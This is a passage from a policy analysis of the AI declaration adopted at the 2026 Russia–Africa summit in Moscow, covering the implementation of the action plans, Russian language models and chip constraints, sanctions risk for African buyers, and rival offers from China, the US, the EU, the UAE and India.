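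Ndayishimiye's list nearly matches the table's empty columns, which suggests that at least one African leader saw the weakness of such texts. But he named no AI project, and the closest item Sall mentions is African ownership of technologies and innovations. Ndayishimiye's influence over the plan will also be brief, because his successor should take over around February 2027, soon after the plan begins.

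The previous plan gives a good idea of how such a document works. The Russian Embassy in South Africa's *Russia-Africa Partnership Forum Action Plan 2023–2026* (2023) is the full English text, numbered up to item 181. Russia and the African states only "intend to cooperate" in the areas it covers, so the plan, like the declarations it accompanied, was not a treaty. It does not mention AI. Items 101 to 112 cover digital matters, as do a few others in the chapters on trade, health and education.

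The 2023 action plan also had several items on information security, the subject of the separate St Petersburg declaration, including common approaches, staff training and a new Russia–Africa Dialogue on Information Security. If the negotiators did the same in 2026, the new plan has a group of items on AI. Those items would show more about the parties' intentions than the declaration does, especially if they named a ministry or a year.

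Four items at the end of the 2023 plan dealt with implementation:

- "Relevant" ministries, institutions and organisations were to carry the plan out.
- Existing Russia–Africa bodies were to review progress regularly.
- The parties were to draw up separate roadmaps, programmes and projects, bilateral or multilateral.
- The Partnership Forum's secretariat was to coordinate everything.

The secretariat is in the Russian foreign ministry. This is convenient because someone has the job of chasing replies, but it means one side coordinates a plan that both are supposed to own. The 2023 text named no African counterpart, and there was no budget. If the new plan keeps these arrangements, an African ministry unhappy with an AI project would take its complaint first to an office of the Russian state.

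The AU Commission can also follow up through its yearly political consultations with Russia. The next round is due in 2027, at a place still to be agreed, according to Dawan Africa. It will be the first obvious occasion for the Commission to ask what Russia has done about AI. But the agenda is crowded, and the Commission can't answer for what each African government does with its own schools and budgets.

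Real obligations could arise from bilateral agreements. Two governments can sign a treaty on data centres, or a ministry can sign a contract with a Russian company, and either can contain deadlines, prices and penalties. The declaration would serve as background, perhaps cited in the opening lines. Such deals would differ a lot from country to country. Egypt, with a large civil service and many engineers, can negotiate terms that a small state may not be able to get.

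### Thirty-three documents or more than sixty agreements?

Two of Putin's advisers gave different totals for the documents signed in Moscow. On 26 October, Ushakov told reporters that the summit would end with a package of 33 documents, according to RIA Novosti. After the summit, Anton Kobyakov announced more than 60 official agreements on the Telegram channel of Roscongress, the foundation that stages Russia's big state-backed forums. The Insider repeated Kobyakov's figure.

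The two numbers are compatible because they cover different things. Ushakov forecast the results of the summit, while Kobyakov counted afterwards and included deals from the Economic and Humanitarian Forum.

The two totals can be roughly reconciled. Ushakov gave 33 as a total straight after listing the three main documents, so it probably includes them, which leaves 30. The Insider describes Kobyakov's agreements as additional to the three. If all 30 went ahead and Kobyakov counted them, at least another 30 came from the forum or were added late. This is plausible but can't be confirmed without the two lists. At such events, "agreement" can also mean anything from a treaty between governments to a memorandum in which two universities promise to keep in contact.

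Neither adviser's count, as reported, listed parties or subjects, so it is unclear whether any of the documents concerns AI or digital services. The Insider's review of the summit mentions no signed AI contract in its section on AI, space and technology. In the remarks RIA Novosti quotes, Putin named no company, country or product to support his claim about Russian digital services in Africa. The summit therefore produced an AI declaration but no AI deal whose parties and terms are known. Some of the 60 documents may well concern digital services or AI, since officials had advertised both as themes of the forum.

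### What became of earlier promises

It is hard to tell whether the digital items in the 2023–2026 plan have been carried out, because most are worded so loosely that almost any activity would count. Under item 42, Russia and Africa were to strengthen collaboration in the digital economy by sharing best practices and ideas, which a single conference would satisfy. Under item 101, they were only to explore possibilities for cooperation in information and communications technologies. Other items were a little more specific and covered training in telemedicine and e-government, advice on modernising the computer systems of tax and customs offices, and partnerships to digitalise health care.

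Elsewhere, the same plan contains a precise commitment to hold a Russia–Africa parliamentary conference every year, which is easy to verify. Among the digital and training items, two come close to this standard. One is the dialogue on information security, since it is possible to check whether it exists. The other is item 154, an advanced training programme for senior and mid-level civil servants.

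The training programme is the best documented. Item 154 describes it as a "transfer of competencies" in public administration. According to HSE University, an exchange programme on digital public administration was presented at a round table with nearly the same title, at the forum alongside the St Petersburg summit. The university's Centre for African Studies had prepared the exchange programme with Innopraktika, a Russian organisation that promotes technology projects. Its coordinator, Andrey Maslov, said it would start in St Petersburg that autumn. The e-governance session in Sochi in 2024 and Putin's remarks on training in Moscow are later evidence of similar work.

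These statements suggest that the training has continued in some form, but they all come from its providers, and none says how many African officials took part or how they used the training at home. Judging by the order of events, item 154 seems to have been written around a programme that Russian institutions had already prepared. If so, the AI items most likely to be carried out by 2029 are those for which a Russian university or company already has a course or product ready.

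Much less information is available about the other digital items. The AU and Russia reviewed the plan in July, but Dawan Africa reports no results for individual items. In Cairo in December 2025, Egyptian foreign minister Badr Abdelatty said the participants had summed up the results of the previous stage, according to *Russia-Africa Forum agree plan of actions for 2026-2029*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. His quoted remarks don't include those results.

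Abdelatty's remarks also give reason to be cautious about announcements in general. He said the meeting had agreed a new plan, but Daily News Egypt's *African nations, Russia convene in Cairo to draft 2026-2029 strategic action plan* reported that the ministers had come to begin drafting it. The leaders approved the finished plan ten months later, with a different starting year. The ministers may have agreed in December to an outline, or only to the need for a plan.

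Lack of funding is another reason to doubt that the declaration will be carried out. Klomegah (2025) argued in *Russia's Economic Influence in Africa Lags Behind Its Geopolitical Rhetoric* that two years into the 2023–2026 plan, Russia still had no concrete budget for development projects in Africa and its financial institutions weren't prepared to invest there. This is a commentator's judgement rather than an audit, but it fits the plan, which set aside no funds. A data centre would need a dedicated budget, though training officials in St Petersburg is cheap enough to continue without one.

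### The trade target

Trade is a clearer test because Putin gave a number. During the first summit in October 2019, TASS reported in a headline that he considered it possible to double Russia–Africa trade in four to five years. The Insider and others have treated this as a promise, though it was weaker than one. Putin said in Sochi that trade was a little over $20 billion in 2018, so doubling it meant reaching roughly $40 billion by 2023 or 2024.

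In Moscow he put the current level at $27 billion a year and called it "only the beginning", according to Telyashev. That is about a third more than in 2018 and about two-thirds of the target, at least two years after the deadline. Doubling in five years would have required growth of about 15% a year, but the actual rate has been nearer 4%. Some of that growth is inflation, since the figures are in dollars and prices have risen a good deal since 2018.

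In the remarks Telyashev quotes, Putin gave no reason for the shortfall. Russian officials usually blame Western sanctions, which make it harder to pay for, insure and ship goods. The 2023 plan fits that explanation, since it includes items on settling trade in national currencies and linking Russian and African banks directly. Sanctions clearly contributed, as did the pandemic, but the heaviest sanctions came in 2022, more than two years into the period, and Klomegah's point about missing investment would apply without them. Both problems would make the costlier parts of the AI declaration harder to carry out, because AI hardware is expensive and Western export controls restrict Russia's own supply of advanced chips.

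The trade record can't be applied directly to AI, because a government has more control over how many students it trains than over how much its companies sell. But the trade target had a figure and a time period, so anybody could see that it was missed. The published AI provisions have neither, so in 2029 officials will be able to call them a success almost regardless of what has been done.

### Since the summit

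No AI project, budget or working group under the declaration had become widely known by early December 2026, five weeks after the leaders adopted it. This is weak evidence about whether the declaration will be carried out, because the action plan starts in 2027 and ministries rarely act in the weeks after a summit.

Another subject from the summit, the damage colonial rule did to African states, had a firmer timetable from the start. Russian researchers and African colleagues are working on a method for assessing it, with a laboratory due to open in Uganda in November 2026 and preliminary results due in 2027, according to The Insider. For AI, the dates known so far are the start of the plan in January and the AU–Russia consultations later in 2027. A published AI item in the plan, or a bilateral contract with a named ministry and a price, would be the first solid sign that someone has begun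 to act on the declaration.

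## What AI can Russia supply?

Russia can offer African governments working language models, some digital services and places at its universities. It has much less computing power to offer, because its factories can't make advanced chips and Western governments restrict sales of them to Russia. A government that runs a downloaded Russian model on its own machines would depend on Russia less than one that rents a service from Moscow.

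Russian officials describe the offer more confidently. Maksim Oreshkin, the deputy head of Putin's administration, told journalists from Russia and Africa on 28 October that Russian models were only about 6 to 12 months behind American and Chinese ones, Life.ru reported. A month earlier, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko had claimed that Russian models compete with foreign ones and beat them in some areas, according to Vedomosti's *Григоренко: российские ИИ превосходят иностранные по отдельным направлениям* (2026).

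### The models

The two main developers are Sber and Yandex. Sber, Russia's largest bank, is state-controlled and has run a chatbot called GigaChat since 2023. Yandex began as a search engine and now also runs taxis, deliveries and a cloud business. Its models include the YandexGPT series and Alice AI, which it launched in October 2025 to power its assistant.

In November 2025 Sber published a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra as an open-weight model. It has 702 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only about 36 billion of them for each piece of text. This saves a lot of calculation, but the computer still has to hold all 702 billion in memory. At one byte each, they take up roughly 700 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte makes the model fit, usually with some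 loss of quality.

Sber published a much smaller model, GigaChat 3 Lightning, at the same time. It has 10 billion parameters and needs about 10 gigabytes of memory, so a university department could run it on one good graphics card. It is weaker than the larger model but probably more useful to many African institutions.

Both come with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

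Yandex has set tighter terms. In 2025 it released the weights of YandexGPT 5 Lite, an 8-billion-parameter model, but allowed free commercial use only up to 10 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of output a month. If an average answer takes 300 tokens, the limit allows about 1,100 answers a day, which is enough to test a service in one district but not to run it nationally.

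Some Russian models are also built on Chinese ones. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published weights of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is legal and common, and it saves a great deal of compute. But an African team could start from the same weights without Russian help, so the Russian contribution is what Yandex added afterwards.

### How far behind are they?

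Oreshkin's estimate is hard to check because, in Life.ru's account, he did not name a test or the models he was comparing. A proper comparison would require giving Russian, American and Chinese models the same test and finding when an American or Chinese model first reached the Russian model's score. Russian models rarely appear in the international rankings that would make this possible.

The best-known Russian benchmark, MERA, tests ability in Russian, so its results show little about how a model handles French or Hausa. The Alliance for AI, the developers' association that wrote the ethical principles for AI exports, runs the benchmark. Sber and Yandex are both members, so the results are not independent, though they may be fair.

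GigaChat 3 Ultra's design closely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model published 11 months earlier, in December 2024. This suggests a lag near the upper end of Oreshkin's range, but only roughly, because models with similar designs can perform very differently. A year's lag might not matter for a chatbot that answers questions about school fees, but it would matter a lot for software that writes code or carries out long tasks by itself.

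Oreshkin's main argument for Russian models was that they take better account of a country's languages, culture and history than American and Chinese ones, and can give priority to local content. He said Sber and Yandex work with partners in friendly countries to train their models further.

This is plausible for Russia's neighbours. Sber said it had added ten languages to GigaChat 3's training data, including Chinese, Arabic, Uzbek and Kazakh. Arabic is useful across North Africa, although people there speak dialects that differ a good deal from the written language. There is no comparable evidence for Hausa, Yoruba or Wolof. Yandex's separate translation service covers some African languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Malagasy, so the company has at least collected text in them.

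To add a language to a model, developers first need a large body of text, which is scarce for most African languages, and permission to use it. They then train the model further on that text, and afterwards on examples of good questions and answers written by fluent speakers. They may also have to change how the software splits words into tokens. A model designed around Russian and English tends to split an Amharic sentence into many small tokens, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

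An African buyer could test Oreshkin's claim fairly cheaply. IrokoBench, a set of tests published in 2024, covers reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in more than a dozen African languages. In the published results, the models tested did much worse in those languages than in English. A ministry could run GigaChat on the same questions before signing anything, ideally along with a few hundred real enquiries from its citizens.

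### Chips and data centres

Western export controls are the biggest constraint on the AI Russia can supply. The United States sharply tightened its controls on technology exports to Russia in February 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The controls also cover many chips made in other countries with American technology, so Russia can't simply buy from a factory in Taiwan instead. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to Russia or China. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Russia by then.

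Russia can't make its own replacements for these chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped producing Russian processors such as the Baikal in 2022. The Russian manufacturer Mikron uses processes of about 90 nanometres, which the industry's leaders introduced in the early 2000s. Nvidia's H100 is made with a 5-nanometre-class process. These numbers are partly marketing labels, but the gap is still many generations of equipment.

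Russian companies still use chips from before the war, including the A100s in three supercomputers that Yandex built in 2021. They also import newer ones through other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year. Each server can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained up to about 8,900. That many would be useful to a leading Russian company, but the American company xAI put 100,000 chips into a single data centre in the same year.

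Russia's other option is China. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered the government and Sber to deepen cooperation with China on AI. Chinese companies make their own AI chips and publish models that Russian developers can build on. But Chinese chipmakers are also under American controls and have plenty of customers at home, so they may have few chips to spare.

Russia has lost people as well as hardware. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, attributes Russia's growing technological isolation to sanctions, the departure of foreign companies, emigration and the Kremlin's security policy. Yandex split in 2024, when its Dutch parent sold the Russian business and kept a cloud company, Nebius, with more than a thousand employees. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, now rents out advanced AI chips that Yandex can't legally buy from Nvidia.

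Scarce chips affect hosting more than downloads. Once Sber has trained and published a model, people in Zambia can download it and run it without using Sber's chips. A hosted service uses those chips every time somebody asks a question, so Zambian users would compete with Russian ones for the same machines. Russia could probably host a pilot for one ministry easily, but hosting daily services for millions of people in several countries would be much harder.

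Russia has also set aside data-centre capacity for domestic needs. On 2 November 2026, four days after the summit, Putin signed a decree requiring owners of private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for keeping Russia's IT infrastructure running, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026). The other 90% remains available to customers, and most data centres contain ordinary servers rather than AI chips. Still, the government evidently sees a risk of shortages or outages, and foreign customers have reason to ask who would lose service first.

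The connection to Russian servers is another concern. *Russia's new digital authoritarianism* (Zavadskaya, 2026), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes how the Russian authorities moved in 2025 and 2026 from blocking individual websites to controlling access to whole networks. These measures targeted users inside Russia, but a clinic in Bamako that used a server in Moscow would still depend on a network that the state is increasingly willing to restrict.

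Russia could instead sell complete machines with the AI already installed, which are among the resources listed in the AI declaration. If the machines contained smuggled American chips, the buyer could also be violating US export rules, which forbid anyone to knowingly buy, use or service illegally exported goods. If the chips were Chinese, the buyer might do better to order from China.

### Would an African buyer risk sanctions?

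Sanctions pose a real risk to a government that pays Sber, and a smaller one to a government that only downloads its models. In April 2022 the US Treasury put the bank, formally called Sberbank, under full blocking sanctions. These freeze any of its assets that are in the United States or held by Americans, and forbid Americans to deal with it. They don't directly forbid Kenyan or Senegalese institutions to do so.

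Those institutions can face secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties that deal with a sanctioned firm. A US executive order of December 2023 allowed the Treasury to punish foreign banks for significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that base to include everyone blocked under its main Russia programme, and named Sberbank as an example. A bank that breaks the rule can lose its accounts with American banks and so its ability to make dollar payments.

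Suppose a ministry in Nairobi agreed to pay Sber $5 million a year for a hosted assistant. The ministry would have to pay through a bank, which would have to decide whether one software contract was worth any risk to its dollar business. The bank would very likely refuse, even if the US Treasury would never have noticed. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a blocked Russian bank evade sanctions. American rules exempt some trade, such as food and medicine, but a government chatbot is unlikely to qualify.

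Yandex is in principle a less risky partner, since it was not on the US blocking list in 2025, but banks may still hesitate to process any payment to Moscow. Sanctions lists change often, so a buyer would have to check both the lists and the ownership of the company it is dealing with on the day it signs.

| Way of getting Russian AI | Who supplies the chips? | Sanctions risk for the buyer | If the supplier withdraws |
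|---|---|---|---|
| Download GigaChat weights | The buyer | Low, as there is no payment to Sber | The model keeps working |
| Pay Sber for a hosted service | Sber | High for the buyer's bank | The service stops |
| Pay Yandex for a hosted service | Yandex | Lower, but banks may refuse | The service stops |
| Buy a server with AI installed | The Russian seller | Depends on the seller and the origin of the chips | The server works until it needs parts |

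A buyer that downloads the model still needs engineers who can install, adapt and secure it. Many ministries would want Sber's help with that, and paying for it would bring back the sanctions problem.

### What is already running in Africa?

Oreshkin told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that Russian digital platforms with AI services operate in dozens of countries, RT reported. The number is believable, but it includes consumer apps and much of the former Soviet Union, so it is a poor measure of how much African public services use Russian AI.

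The clearest African example is the taxi app run by Yango, Yandex's international brand, which started in Abidjan in 2018 and has since spread to other countries, including Ghana, Cameroon, Senegal and Zambia. The app uses machine learning to predict journey times, match drivers with passengers and adjust prices. It works at scale, but the company keeps the software, and an Ivorian ministry gains no AI capability of its own when people in Abidjan order cars through it.

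Other current projects are digital but not mainly about AI. Kaspersky, a Moscow-based cybersecurity company, has sold its products in Africa for years. Angola has a Russian-built communications satellite, Angosat-2, launched in October 2022. In Uganda, a Russian company won a contract for number plates that let the authorities track vehicles, which are more a surveillance product than a public service.

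Angosat also shows that Russian projects can take a long time, but that Moscow sometimes completes them. Angola ordered its first satellite in 2009. It reached orbit in December 2017 but failed soon afterwards. Russia built a replacement, which gave Angola a working satellite 13 years after the original order.

The projects that officials announced in Moscow are much vaguer. Putin said Russian businesses were introducing digital services but, as quoted by RIA Novosti, gave no example. Oreshkin described joint work on models but named no African partner in Life.ru's account. There is no well-known case of an African government using a Russian language model in a public service.

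Unannounced pilots may exist, since companies often test software with a ministry for months before either side mentions it. But for now, a government considering a Russian model would struggle to find another African government to ask for a reference.

### How many of the 40,000 students study AI?

Training is where Russia has the most experience, and Putin's figure of about 40,000 African students is plausible. He gave the number as almost 35,000 at the 2023 summit in St Petersburg, so the new figure would mean a fast rise of some 14% in three years.

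The figure of 40,000 students covers every subject, and no published breakdown shows how many study AI or computing. Medicine has long been one of the most popular choices for foreigners at Russian universities, and others study engineering, agriculture or Russian. Quoting the total in a discussion of AI therefore makes the supply of future specialists look much larger than it is.

If 5% of the students, or 2,000 people, were in computing and their courses took five years on average, around 400 would graduate each year, or seven or eight per African country. At 10%, it would be about 15 per country. Only some would specialise in AI, and some would stay in Russia or move elsewhere. These percentages are assumptions, but even at 10%, most countries would get only a small group.

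Even five good engineers could adapt GigaChat Lightning or another open-weight model for a national archive, and compare suppliers before the government spent money. Teaching them also avoids most of the chip problem, because students can learn a lot on modest hardware. Language is more of an obstacle, because many foreign students spend a preparatory year learning Russian, while most AI research and programming documentation is in English.

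For the same money, Russia could reach more people by sending lecturers to African universities or teaching online. Short courses for civil servants don't produce people who can build models. An African government that wanted specialists would have to ask for a set number of places each year in particular degree programmes.

### Does Russia have full digital sovereignty?

All these offers rest on Putin's claim that Russia has a technological independence that almost nobody else can match. News reports gave different versions of the claim, mainly because he made it more than once.

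| Date in October 2026 | Occasion | What Putin said |
|---|---|---|
| 28, early afternoon | Plenary of the Economic and Humanitarian Forum | Russia has the whole chain for creating generative models |
| 28, late afternoon | Technology exhibition | Only the US, China and Russia have a full set of sovereign technological capabilities |
| 29, evening | Remarks to journalists | Russia, with the US and China, is one of the few countries "acquiring" full sovereignty in digital technologies |

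Life.ru reported the remark about generative models, which produce content such as text and images. RT quoted Putin's remark about the exhibition, in which he listed the three countries and said nobody else had the full set. He spoke of "technological" capabilities, which Life.ru paraphrased as digital sovereignty, a narrower idea.

The next evening, RIA Novosti quoted the weaker version, that Russia is one of a few countries acquiring digital sovereignty. The Russian verb, *priobretayet*, describes something still in progress. RIA Novosti described Russia as having digital sovereignty in one headline for the story and as acquiring it in the other. Both "one of three that have it" and "one of a few acquiring it" accurately report something he said, but the second implies that Russia does not yet fully have digital sovereignty.

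The Insider summarised the claim in its stronger form and examined it in Antifake, its fact-checking section. The claim can be tested against the ordinary meaning of digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to run and regulate its own digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers or governments.

Russia does well on digital services. Its leading search engine, social network, online marketplaces, bank-card system and government services portal are all domestic, and few countries have so much domestic software in daily use. When Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia in March 2022, domestic card payments kept working. Sber says it trained its chatbot, GigaChat 3, from scratch, but an African finance minister worried about foreign sanctions could reasonably be more interested in the payment system.

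The claim that Russia has the whole chain for making AI models is wrong, because the country can't manufacture the chips that train them. Its mobile networks have also developed slowly. Russian operators launched their first commercial 5G networks only in September 2026, in 16 large cities, after years of regulatory disputes and sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Launches First 5G Networks After Years of Delays* (2026).

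No country, including the United States and China, has "full" digital sovereignty if that means needing nobody else. American AI companies depend on factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Netherlands, and China can't buy the most advanced of those machines. Even if "full" only means having most of the important parts, Russia isn't obviously in the top three. South Korea, for example, has its own search engine and language models, makes advanced chips, and launched 5G in 2019.

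In September, Oreshkin had already placed Russia among the three leading countries for AI sovereignty, Prime reported. The British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st out of 83 countries in its 2024 Global AI Index. The index measures investment, innovation and use, so a country could rank low on it and still be fairly independent of foreign suppliers. But an African buyer needs to consider the quality of a product as well as the supplier's independence, because independence doesn't guarantee quality.

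## What do African governments want from AI partners, and who else offers it?

African governments want the electricity, computing power, trained people and data in their own languages that they need to build and run AI themselves. They set this out in two documents of their own before the Moscow summit. China, the American cloud companies and the Gulf states can offer more chips or money than Russia, though some of what they have announced for Africa is still only planned.

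### What the African documents ask for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) came first. The AU's Executive Council, which consists of ministers, adopted it in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. It has five focus areas:

- using AI in fields such as farming, health, education and public services;
- limiting its risks;
- building up infrastructure, data and skills;
- attracting investment;
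- cooperating within Africa and with other regions.

Fifteen action areas fall under these, ranging from AI regulation and technical standards to retraining people whose jobs are at risk. The strategy also warns that developers usually take data from rich countries, so their systems may work badly or unfairly for Africans.

It asks foreign partners to support African efforts to build datasets, computing power, skills and research. A subscription to a ready-made chatbot would do little to meet this request.

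Under the strategy, the AU Commission is also supposed to make AI a key subject in its partnerships with other powers, so AU officials had their own reason to want AI in a text with Russia. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists the implementation period as 2025 to 2030. The Russian–African action plan for 2027–2029 falls entirely within that period.

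The second document, the Kigali declaration, is more concrete. Ministers and officials signed it in Rwanda on 4 April 2025, and AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the full text. The signatories are the AU, Smart Africa (an alliance of African governments for digital policy) and 52 states. Of the 54 African countries that Russia counts, the only ones that did not sign are Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had broken off relations with Rwanda that January.

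The governments promised "sovereign" computing infrastructure for every region of the continent, with regional data centres joined by a fast network. Universities and start-ups would get affordable access. The governments also promised open datasets and AI models, stronger PhD programmes and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, which could disadvantage every partner from outside Africa. If Malawi's health ministry had to choose between equally good Kenyan and Russian diagnostic programs, it would presumably buy the Kenyan one.

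The declaration announces a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawn from public, private and charitable money. The fund would finance infrastructure, companies, training and research. The declaration doesn't divide the money among these uses, name any contributors or set a deadline. The total is about a hundred times the AU's yearly budget. Split evenly among the 52 states, it would come to a little over $1.1 billion each, enough for one or two large data centres.

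No contribution to the fund was publicly known by early December 2026, 20 months after the signing. Small or private pledges may exist, but donors would probably have announced a large one. According to CADE's short summary, *The Africa Declaration on AI*, the signatories have committed to launch the fund. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) have a separate, smaller plan to raise up to $10 billion for African AI by 2035.

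At their Assembly in February 2026, the African Union's heads of state appointed Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, according to Africa CDC, the AU's public-health agency. A champion is a leader who promotes a subject on the AU's behalf. The Assembly also made Equatorial Guinea's president champion for humanitarian response, according to the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026), the official record of that session. It urged him to advocate for more solidarity and funding, and told the AU Commission to give him technical and logistical help. If Abiy's mandate is similar, he can lobby for AI projects but has no budget to order one.

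The same record describes the AU's reparations programme as "currently underfunded", although reparations were the AU's official theme for 2025. The AU therefore seems unlikely to pay for much AI from its own resources.

Abiy also used the summit to promote Ethiopia. He told the other leaders that his country had founded Africa's first AI institute in 2020, according to *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa* (2026), from the Ethiopian state news agency ENA. ITWeb Africa's *AU Summit highlights Africa’s AI ambitions* reports that Ethiopia presented AI, digital infrastructure and connectivity as pillars of the continent's future. African governments share the aims of the continental strategy, but they also compete to host the institutes and data centres.

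Two months later the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, adopted a communiqué on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the AU was already treating AI as a matter of both development and security when negotiators were preparing the Moscow texts.

### What is missing

Electricity is the most basic shortage. The World Bank and its partner agencies estimated that 565 million people in sub-Saharan Africa lacked electricity in 2023, about 85% of the world total. A data centre needs power day and night, and operators who can't rely on the grid have to pay for diesel generators or batteries. A large data centre drawing 100 megawatts would use about 876 gigawatt-hours a year, probably more than all of Burundi. Running an existing model takes far less power. A server with eight advanced chips draws around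 10 kilowatts, which a hospital or university could supply with solar panels and batteries.

Internet access limits who can use the result. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated in 2025 that a little over a third of people in its Africa region were online, against about three-quarters worldwide. That region excludes Egypt and several other northern countries, where more people are connected. A farmer without a data connection can't open a chatbot, but she could phone a voice service that runs on one. Low internet use also leaves developers with less text in local languages for training models.

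Internet connections also fail. In March 2024, damage to four undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire slowed or cut service in about a dozen African countries. A clinic whose AI system ran on a server abroad could have lost access to it.

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, by most industry estimates, less than 1% of global data-centre capacity. Most of that capacity consists of ordinary servers, not AI chips. Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions, surveyed its users and found that only about 5% of African AI practitioners had the computing power they needed, a result UNDP published in 2024. The rest use free or rented services, and often have to wait in a queue or shrink their experiments to fit.

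Cassava Technologies, an African company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced plans in 2025 to install about 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over three to four years. The chips would greatly expand what African researchers can do.

Data in African languages is also scarce. Africans speak around 2,000 languages, but even Swahili, with well over 100 million speakers, makes up far less than 0.1% of the web text that developers commonly use for training. Many of these languages have little written text of any kind, so researchers have to record speech and pay people to transcribe it.

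This shortage is probably the cheapest to reduce. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $245 of grant money per hour. The whole grant would buy a few dozen AI servers at most.

Figures on trained people are the least reliable. One common estimate is that Africa has about 3% of the world's AI specialists, but the figure depends on who counts as a specialist and on whether Africans working in London or Toronto are included. Countries need specialists even to buy AI well. The continental strategy calls on governments to keep them as well as train them, and keeping them depends partly on pay and on having chips for them to use.

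### What African leaders said in Moscow

Neither of the AU's two representatives in Moscow mentioned AI in the remarks that news reports quoted. Youssouf, the Commission's chairperson, told RIA Novosti that Africa wanted a balanced partnership and needed "investment, technology and know-how", and gave farm machinery as an example. He said Africa's food-security strategy rests on investment, technology and technological independence, and that Russia could help with all three. In the agency's headline, he says Africa needs *Russian* technology, but the word "Russian" isn't in the quotation.

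RT did something similar with Ndayishimiye, the AU's chair. In its headline, RT reports that the continent is hoping for Russia's technologies. In the quotation, he expects Russian solutions in "trade, financing, payment systems and effective investment", which includes some technology but not AI.

On the first day, Ndayishimiye asked for contracts and projects rather than declarations of intent, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report. He also invited Russian companies to invest in Africa's ability to create its own wealth. The report notes that Russia sells far more to Africa than it buys from it.

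AI was among the themes of the programme's first day, along with farming, medicine and nuclear technology, according to a RIA Novosti photo caption. At a session on AI, science and training, a Russian foreign ministry official offered to share his country's AI potential without political conditions, Sputnik reported.

The quotations from Youssouf and Ndayishimiye don't mention AI, which suggests that it was not the first thing they wanted from Russia. Reporters may have left out something they said about it. The AU and Burundi had both signed the Kigali declaration, so the quotations are little evidence that the two men were indifferent to AI.

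### The other offers

The sums in this table are announcements, and most of the largest ones cover far more than AI.

| Partner | What it offers | Announced size | Usual terms | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Cloud services, networks, training, open-weight models | 360 billion yuan (about $50 billion) for all sectors, 2024–2027 | Loans and contracts, often with Chinese suppliers; free licences for many models | Huawei cloud centres in Johannesburg and Cairo; downloadable models |
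| United States and its companies | Cloud services, chips, leading closed models | Microsoft: about $300 million in South Africa by 2027, and $1 billion in Kenya with a partner | Commercial contracts under US export rules | Several cloud centres in South Africa |
| European Union | Cables, research funding, help with regulation | €150 billion for all sectors, 2021–2027 | Grants, loans and guarantees with conditions on their use | Research projects and training; some cable work |
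| United Arab Emirates | AI infrastructure and services | $1 billion | Finance through Emirati state agencies | Little that is publicly known |
| India | Open-source public software, degrees, short courses | No comparable total | Free software; fees or scholarships for students | National ID systems; a university campus in Zanzibar |

**China** made its main pledge, of 360 billion yuan, at a summit with African leaders in Beijing in September 2024. More than half was credit, and the rest was aid and company investment. The digital part included a joint technology centre and 20 demonstration projects, but no separate sum for AI. China's presence is easier to see in the work of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that built a large share of Africa's mobile networks. A ministry can add Huawei's cloud service without looking for a new supplier.

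China's most useful contribution to African AI may be its open-weight models, which African developers can use without signing an agreement. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish strong models, many of them under licences that allow free commercial use. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built Sunflower, a pair of models for 31 Ugandan languages, by downloading Alibaba's Qwen 3 and training it further on local text. It released the models in 2025 without needing a contract with Alibaba.

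Nigeria's government similarly used Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, as the base for N-ATLAS, a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian English.

Open weights have limits. The maker can keep its next model closed, and Chinese models tend to avoid or slant topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which further training only partly fixes. DeepSeek's free app, unlike its weights, sends users' questions to servers in China. Microsoft, a competitor, estimated in January 2026 that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

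**The United States** has moved from offering Africa digital aid to offering credit for buying American AI. In 2022 the Biden administration announced an initiative that was to invest more than $350 million, but the Trump administration closed the US aid agency, USAID, in 2025. That July President Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with government loans and guarantees to help foreign buyers.

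American companies matter more here than the American government. They have the strongest closed models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run cloud centres in South Africa. Their plans elsewhere in Africa have moved slowly. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion project in Kenya around a data centre powered by geothermal energy. They aimed to open a cloud service there within two years, but it wasn't running at the end of 2025.

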